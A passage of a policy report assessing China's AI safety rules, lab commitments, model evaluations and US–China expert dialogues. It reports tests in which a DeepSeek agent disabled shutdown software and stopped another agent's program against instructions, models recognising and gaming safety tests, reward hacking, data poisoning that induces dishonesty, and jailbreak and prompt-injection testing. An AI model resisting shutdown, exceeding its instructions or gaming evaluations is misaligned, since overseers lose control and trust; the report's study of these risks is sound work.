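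Chinese companies do not always share these priorities. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, which meant evading both Chinese import controls and American export controls. Chinese financing documents also describe Moonshot renting banned servers inside China, though the company disputes them. If the American account is right, one of China's best labs wanted to move faster than its government allowed.

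### What would tell the two explanations apart

China's response to new American restrictions will provide better evidence. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for top chips going to overseas data centres that serve large Chinese customers. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot warned its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia hardware budget to Chinese suppliers.

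If Beijing wants to race, it now has more reason to take control of who gets chips. As Chinese factories produce more of them, the shortage should also become a less convincing reason for not racing. The following signs would help show whether the government is unable to race or doesn't want to.

| What to watch | If Beijing wants to race but lacks the means | If it has little wish to race |
|---|---|---|
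| New Chinese-made chips | The state steers them to one or two labs for giant training runs | Companies use most of them to run services |
| Foreign chips | Beijing lifts its import limits | It keeps the limits to protect Chinese chipmakers |
| Money | The state pays for training that labs cannot afford | Labs go on depending on sales and investors |
| The best models | Labs stop publishing them | Labs keep giving them away |

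In late 2026, most of the visible evidence fits the right-hand column. Leading Chinese labs still publish the weights of their models, which Beijing would be unlikely to permit if it saw them as decisive weapons. Tencent told investors in November that its cloud business mostly runs models for customers and that Chinese chips do this well, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent both expect their spending on AI infrastructure to fall after 2028. Companies expecting an all-out race would not plan this way, although falling chip prices could let them buy more compute for less money.

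Other signs are less comforting. Alibaba says it is already training its next model on its own chips, and that those chips will be able to support training very large models by early 2027. Reuters has reported that Beijing told AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that it sees their knowledge as a strategic asset. All of this evidence is public, so it might not reveal a secret project in a military data centre, though one large enough to compete at the frontier would need chips and engineers that China's companies would miss.

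### What a developer must do before release

China's domestic rules provide a different kind of evidence: how much delay and expense Beijing will impose on its own companies, and for what purpose. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other bodies issued in 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. TC260, the standards committee, set out detailed tests in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company launching a chatbot has to do the following:

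1. Check the training data. The company samples each source before using it and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. It also filters the data with lists of banned keywords.
2. Test the model. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.
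3. Apply for approval. The company sends its safety assessment, keyword lists and test questions to the provincial office of the regulator, which tries out the model for itself and passes the application to Beijing. The company also has to register its algorithm.
4. Launch the service and display its registration details. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model can use a simpler local registration.
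5. Label the output. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed a label that people can notice in many settings, and files have needed a hidden one in their metadata. Online platforms have to check for these labels.
6. Keep monitoring. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities.

The third step is officially a "filing", but it works like a licence because a company cannot launch without completing it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. No American company needs federal approval to release a chatbot.

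### Control of content and control of dangerous capabilities

The review mainly covers a model's output. Its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. It then covers discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Many of the 31 are ordinary consumer protection issues.

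None of the required tests measures whether a model could help build a biological weapon, break into a network, deceive its testers or copy itself to another computer. TC260's drafters asked developers to pay attention to such long-term dangers but set no pass mark for them. A model that gives only politically acceptable answers could therefore pass the review and still be dangerous. The rules also don't limit how much compute a company may use for training.

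A bigger gap is timing, because the Interim Measures, China's most demanding AI rule, exempt companies and research institutes until they offer a service to the public in mainland China. A lab could train a powerful model, use it internally to speed up its own AI research and never apply for review. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI are especially concerned about this use.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later, but it does not require developers to pass any new tests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite a broader AI law, which the government had been preparing since 2023, as a sign that China takes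 governance seriously, but the State Council left the draft out of its legislative plan for 2025.

These rules are strong evidence that Beijing fears what AI might tell its citizens, but only weak evidence that it fears losing control of AI. They give more reason to think that China could carry out an agreement. The state already requires hundreds of services to be tested before launch, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new agency. It would also have to extend the review to training and internal use, where companies have more to hide. Moonshot's alleged evasion of import controls suggests that some companies would try to evade the review.

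Adding compulsory tests for deception or self-copying would also be stronger evidence of Beijing's concern than TC260's voluntary framework is. Such tests would slow Chinese labs down and might block a profitable model, without protecting the Party from criticism. Beijing would have little reason to impose them unless it took the danger seriously.

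## Safety commitments and alignment research at Chinese labs and institutes

Chinese law mostly leaves companies to decide what to do about models that might deceive their makers or resist shutdown. By mid-2026, the leading Chinese labs had publicly done little about these dangers, and much less than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. China's research institutes were doing more, but none appeared to have the power to delay a release. That autumn, several companies began to take their own precautions.

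### What the companies promised

Zhipu made the most demanding promise when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a dozen other companies. Each company agreed to publish a framework by February 2025 setting out which risks from its models it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. No one is responsible for enforcing the commitments, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Zhipu had not done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading AI companies on their safety practices. Mistral, a French company that also signed, had not published one either.

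In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and research frontier risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. But the commitments don't specify any danger that would require a company to stop, and the alliance cannot punish companies that ignore them. China Media Project adds that the Party's political goals constrain individual companies and scientists. If so, labs might abandon their commitments if Beijing's priorities change.

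The *AI Safety Index* found no frontier safety framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it does not cover Moonshot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide that had such a framework by November 2025.

Since then, Chinese companies have taken some practical steps. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department. It also covered Moonshot's curbs on cyberattacks by its Kimi models and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. A staged release delays a product, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a commitment. None of these steps commits a company to doing the same with its next model.

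American labs have published far more safety commitments than Chinese labs, but have since weakened some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable replacement. Some of the American companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This lets them cite the missing Chinese frameworks as a reason to continue, and Chinese companies can use the weakened American frameworks in the same way.

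### The institutes and their powers

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was founded in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", as MIRI notes.

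In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the Association's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but thought it faced substantial challenges at home. So far, its influence comes from bringing people together. According to Concordia AI, the Association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The Association has no known power to make a company hand over a model for testing, and the internet regulator still decides which chatbots can launch.

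The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable tester in the network. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, describes its work in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory trains large models itself, which gives its engineers knowledge that outside testers lack, and it runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. But it receives government support, has commercial operations and might have to judge its own competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve the model.

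Institutes in Beijing work more on deciding which risks matter. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance develops international standards for evaluation. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Yi Zeng, has built a set of tests that includes catastrophic and existential risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* also describes responses to a more immediate problem. After the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Zeng's institute released a tool for auditing its security, and the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for its users.

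CAICT also tests models, but companies choose whether to take part. Ding reports in *ChinAI #351* that CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. A company that expected a bad result could presumably decline to register.

### What Chinese researchers have found

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". The total depends on what Concordia counted as frontier safety, and it is weak evidence about the companies, since a university can publish many papers that no lab uses. The count is also old, and Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference in 2025 and 2026, thought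 the field had changed a great deal between the two.

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework similar to those that Zhipu and the others had promised in Seoul. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each danger has a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent frontier models that year and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. The framework isn't binding on companies, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could ignore a finding that one of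 their models had crossed a red line.

The laboratory's researchers later found that if only 1 to 5 percent of the training data was bad, a model could become dishonest on subjects unrelated to that data. If this holds for commercial models, a lab that is careless with its data could accidentally produce a deceptive model, and the content checks that Chinese law requires might not reveal the deception.

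Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that gives models a "risk index", which combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report from the platform, found that the highest index to date had risen in a year by 50 percent for loss of control and 31 percent for cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply in risk and then improved on cyberattacks. By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it said that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia advises on AI safety in China and has an interest in showing that the Chinese field is serious,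 so its finding that the American models were safer is especially credible.

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model for loss of control came in October 2026 from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model acting as an agent. When testers warned the model that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials. That rate fell to 2 percent when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere. The Fangcun researchers concluded that the model could put finishing a task ahead of acting cautiously.

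The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was pursuing its task too persistently rather than acting on a settled wish to survive. That is still a problem, because users will not always remember to tell an agent that they may switch it off. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek versions on several tests, including tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. Fangcun took no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne notes that Chinese groups rarely criticise domestic models in public like this. Fangcun was testing for behaviour that TC260 had warned about a month earlier.

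Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness until recently, but were close to American models by June 2026. A good test result may therefore overstate how safely a model from either country will behave in ordinary use.

### Grades for company practice

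For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in four of the areas. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI at or above human level.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
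|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The widest gap is between three American companies and everyone else. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI, and higher than both xAI and Meta on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks and real incidents. The two Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, where the reviewers found little to evaluate. The leading companies also had serious shortcomings. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do serious harm, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished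 only after broad use inside the company.

Zhipu and DeepSeek have both improved slightly since July 2025, when they scored 0.62 and 0.37 overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). But both received lower grades in July 2026 than in December 2025, even though the December edition had credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk. The institute has changed its indicators between editions, so small changes in score mean little.

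The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and one indicator it uses to grade AI companies is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by including Yi Zeng on the review panel and giving the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. The reviewers still thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected the rules those companies work under, and called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

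The institute relies mainly on published evidence and admits that it often can't tell whether a company takes few precautions or just doesn't publish them. Zhipu answered its questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not (nor did xAI and Mistral). A Chinese lab could therefore be safer than its grade suggests. Secrecy still matters for an agreement, because a rival can't take into account precautions it can't see.

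### Government tests and open weights

Testing the models themselves avoids this problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, roughly equal overall to an American model from December 2025.

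CAISI's tests of the Zhipu model's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak added. The testers also gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It resisted all the publicly known attacks that hide instructions in an agent's emails or documents. Zhipu had published no results on any of these safeguards.

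CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu might add to its online service, while it tested the American models with their developers' filters on. Zhipu's own service might have done better. But anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it the way CAISI did, so this was a reasonable test for judging misuse.

Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's model scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). It did not reach the hardest goal, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open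 weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 was less dangerous than the American models in these tests because it was less capable; UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China. Its questions for testing refusals are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly. But evidence from China is consistent with CAISI's findings. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank there tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

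Even a careful developer has less control over a model once its weights are public. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. Moonshot gave up that control when it released Kimi K3's weights, and any curbs it builds into its next model won't affect existing copies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a UK AISI warning that defenders had only a short time to prepare before the cyber capabilities of today's best models might be available without the same safeguards. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

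### Why Chinese labs do less

People in the Chinese industry often blame the chip shortage for limited safety work. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, several told Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society that labs short of compute are more likely to cut corners on testing. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. Hajdari also reports that many Chinese labs lack the compute for extensive safety training.

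Scarce compute could well explain limited safety training, which needs the same chips as making models more capable. It doesn't explain why the companies have no safety framework or whistleblower policy, which take staff time to write but almost no compute. Fangcun needed only three weeks and DeepSeek's ordinary public service to run its tests. xAI has far more compute than Zhipu and still scored lower. People who want American chips also have an obvious reason to say that a lack of chips makes AI dangerous.

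The labs' different view of risk explains more. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though it was getting more attention at some institutes. The labs also tended to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". A company that expects only this has little reason to plan for AI it can't control. Alibaba has less of an excuse, because its chief executive has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

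Some executives at Chinese labs may not care about safety, and outsiders can't easily rule that out. But American companies also do more on safety when the law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as deadlines under American state laws and European rules approached. If the Chinese government required labs to publish frameworks and test for deception, they would probably do so fairly quickly, although a company can satisfy such a rule on paper without changing its practices.

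### What company conduct reveals about Beijing

The safety work that Chinese labs leave undone is some evidence of what the government has been willing to tolerate. Chinese officials allowed companies to release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the releases as an unacceptable risk. The inference is sound for those models, which were well behind the best American ones at hacking, but it does not show that officials would allow the open release of a much more capable model. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce stricter rules for some open models than for others.

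Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that investors expect the state to underwrite its success. The state therefore has more influence over DeepSeek than over most labs, yet DeepSeek had the lowest score of the three Chinese companies in the index. This suggests that the government had not required DeepSeek to publish a safety policy in return for its support, though it might have asked for precautions in private.

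Companies' conduct is almost no evidence of whether Beijing would sign limits on AI, and poor evidence of whether it would keep them. Zhipu broke a voluntary promise that the Chinese government had neither made nor enforced, and several Western companies broke or weakened their own promises. Zhipu's record is a better argument against any agreement that would rely on companies in either country to police themselves.

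## What unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts show

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues that go well beyond anything Chinese officials have publicly offered. The signatories have called for a ban on certain kinds of AI behaviour and for research into how governments could check each other's claims. Several of the Chinese scientists advise their government, so their views are some guide to what it might one day accept. But the organisers of these dialogues mostly invited people who already cared about AI safety, and none of the Chinese participants could commit their government to anything.

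### How a Track II dialogue works

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025) gives participants' accounts of its history. The Americans first proposed the dialogue to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who heads the Tsinghua centre. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, later led the American team. By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, in third countries or online. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the meetings.

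The teams soon found that they used the same words differently, so they wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared their governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" rather than negotiating shared ones. They kept the discussions private, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly.

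R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) how such talks can influence policy. Officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for 100 hours, but outside experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Each government can then adopt an idea or disown it with "total deniability". *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that participants could unintentionally disclose what their country's AI can do in areas such as cyberattacks.

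In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts, in Geneva in July and October 2023. A private mediation organisation, the Shaikh Group, convened the meetings, and the American and Chinese governments knew about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Because ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, the American labs heard Chinese academics' views on safety without learning what their Chinese competitors would agree to.

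### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most ambitious statements have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum organises. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series. The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. The signatories warned that future AI might "escape human control altogether" and asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

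The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
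- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce these lines, governments would register the largest models and training runs in their territory. An international audit would judge whether each country's rules were strict enough, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research and Fu Ying. They did not propose a ceiling on compute, so a lab could train a model of any size if it could show that the model was safe. The first red line is also loose enough that Zhipu, which now wants a model that trains itself, could claim to comply because a person had approved the training.

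At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants asked for research that would let governments verify claims by AI developers "and potentially other states". According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), these claims might include a country's declaration of its largest training runs. Methods for checking them might include independent audits, software logs and devices built into AI chips. Yao, Fu and Zhipu's chief scientist signed the statement. This is the clearest sign from any of the dialogues that well-connected Chinese experts could accept foreign checks on China. But they were endorsing research into methods that would protect private information, which is much easier than agreeing to let inspectors in.

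By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants had begun to describe loss of control as a present problem. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two of the signatories worked at CAICT, the government think tank that tests Chinese models, and a third had co-founded the AI company StepFun. Dan Hendrycks, who had proposed deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage, also signed.

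The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mainly about terrorists, criminals and other people outside governments who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists all four founders as signatories. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), mentions loss of control only as a later danger. It calls for each leading AI country to test models for itself, but not for countries to check one another.

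The narrower focus probably made agreement easier, since neither government wants terrorists to have these tools, but it also made the London declaration less relevant to an AI race. Still, one of its demands would require a substantial concession from China. The signatories wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, requiring developers to test models before release and delay the most dangerous ones. They considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which the leading Chinese labs publish and Xi has promoted.

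### Two exchanges in April 2026

The three Americans who travelled to Shanghai and Beijing that April to discuss loss of control were Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official; Mark Beall, who had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre; and Karson Elmgren, who studied Chinese AI policy. They spoke at two conferences and held private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly presented a method for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for a coming attack.

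They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Their published account explains the American case in some detail but quotes no Chinese counterpart and describes no Chinese proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology published it just before the Trump–Xi summit to argue for more talks. The account is good evidence that Chinese officials and experts were willing to discuss loss of control with Americans, but weak evidence of what they thought about it.

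On 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the US Capitol with Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts, who joined by video. The Chinese experts were Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing safety institute, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

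Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript of the discussion with the two researchers, Zeng and Xue. Zeng said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and noted that he and Xue had both backed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing it for now. Xue called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. He denied that the United States and China were in an AI race and wanted them to work together on safety standards and protocols. He conceded that Chinese regulation had "weaknesses and problems here and there". Neither man said what China in particular should give up.

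Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that Sanders was breaking with both parties, which usually describe AI as a race with China. A Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. The investor Marc Andreessen and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also objected. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. His objection was about who should write the rules, so it would still apply if Zeng and Xue were right about the danger. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

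### Who speaks, and how freely

Zeng says much the same in China. In February 2026 he told a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to rush towards superintelligence and risk an irreversible disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts. The interview shows that a prominent scientist can call for a slowdown in the state press even though Chinese officials had not, at least when talking about the whole world.

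Yao is blunter. He said at a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has publicly praised his work. Zheng Nanning, who has not signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, may be closer to the leadership on this subject. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI reported that three months later he warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", but it is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

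Other senior scientists put less weight on extreme risks, or see a different remedy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons and worried more about deepfake fraud. But he has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and then signed the Beijing red lines. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. His academy has done little safety research. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety to advance at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best safety research.

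Some influential Chinese scientists want to develop AI faster. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and sits on a national political advisory body, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as the modern equivalent of its early nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. His name is not on any of the first four IDAIS statements, and those statements don't show that some Chinese scientists hold this view. The Western participants are just as unrepresentative. Tegmark's opinions, for example, are very different from American policy.

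Political limits also make it hard to tell what Chinese participants believe. Logogram notes that they seldom contradict Party guidelines and may sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. Some may talk about AI safety because they want to join a global elite of far-sighted scientists. But where the Party has not settled its position, experts have considerable freedom. Much of what the three scientists said was in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, so it is unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners.

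Regular participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks are more cautious than the IDAIS signatories about what the two governments could agree to. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic. She prefers small steps, such as a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, because one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that the two countries should build verification instead of waiting for trust. Cryptography could prove to outsiders which model ran and what it did, without revealing its inner workings. Dong also thinks American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting American companies. If Beijing shares these views, it might accept jointly designed checks that keep models secret, but not inspections based on American standards.

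### From a dialogue to an official position

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle seven months later, and Kahl presented this with some pride as a result the dialogue had anticipated. But the United States had already made the principle its policy in 2022, and American officials spent a year persuading Beijing. The dialogue may have shown them that agreement was possible, but there is no public evidence that it changed either government's mind.

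Researchers have traced more clearly how the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of institutes that represents China abroad, came about. Singer and colleagues' account, based on dozens of interviews, begins with the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, Chinese experts signed joint statements with foreign colleagues, and in November China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced safety institutes. In June 2024, Tegmark raised the subject of such institutes at a conference in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about China having its own. The next month, the Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. After rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for the role, the association was launched in Paris in February 2025, with Yao, Xue and Zeng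 among its leaders. At the Shanghai conference that July, an official of China's main planning agency confirmed that the association had government support.

Foreign ideas and contacts therefore helped create a Chinese institution, but it has no power over Chinese labs. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. Elmgren, one of the three, was on the April trip, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published their study, signed the Venice statement. These close ties to the people they describe make their doubts about the government's motives more credible.

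It is harder to show that the dialogues put particular ideas into Chinese policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, with its yellow and red lines, resembles the Venice proposal for early-warning thresholds, and two of the laboratory's scientists signed the Venice statement. But Zhou had suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice. The principle that AI should always stay under human control appeared even earlier, in ethical norms that an advisory committee to the science ministry published in 2021. Xue chaired that committee and Zeng served on it. Their government posts may have given them more influence over policy than anything they signed abroad.

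### The Pugwash precedent

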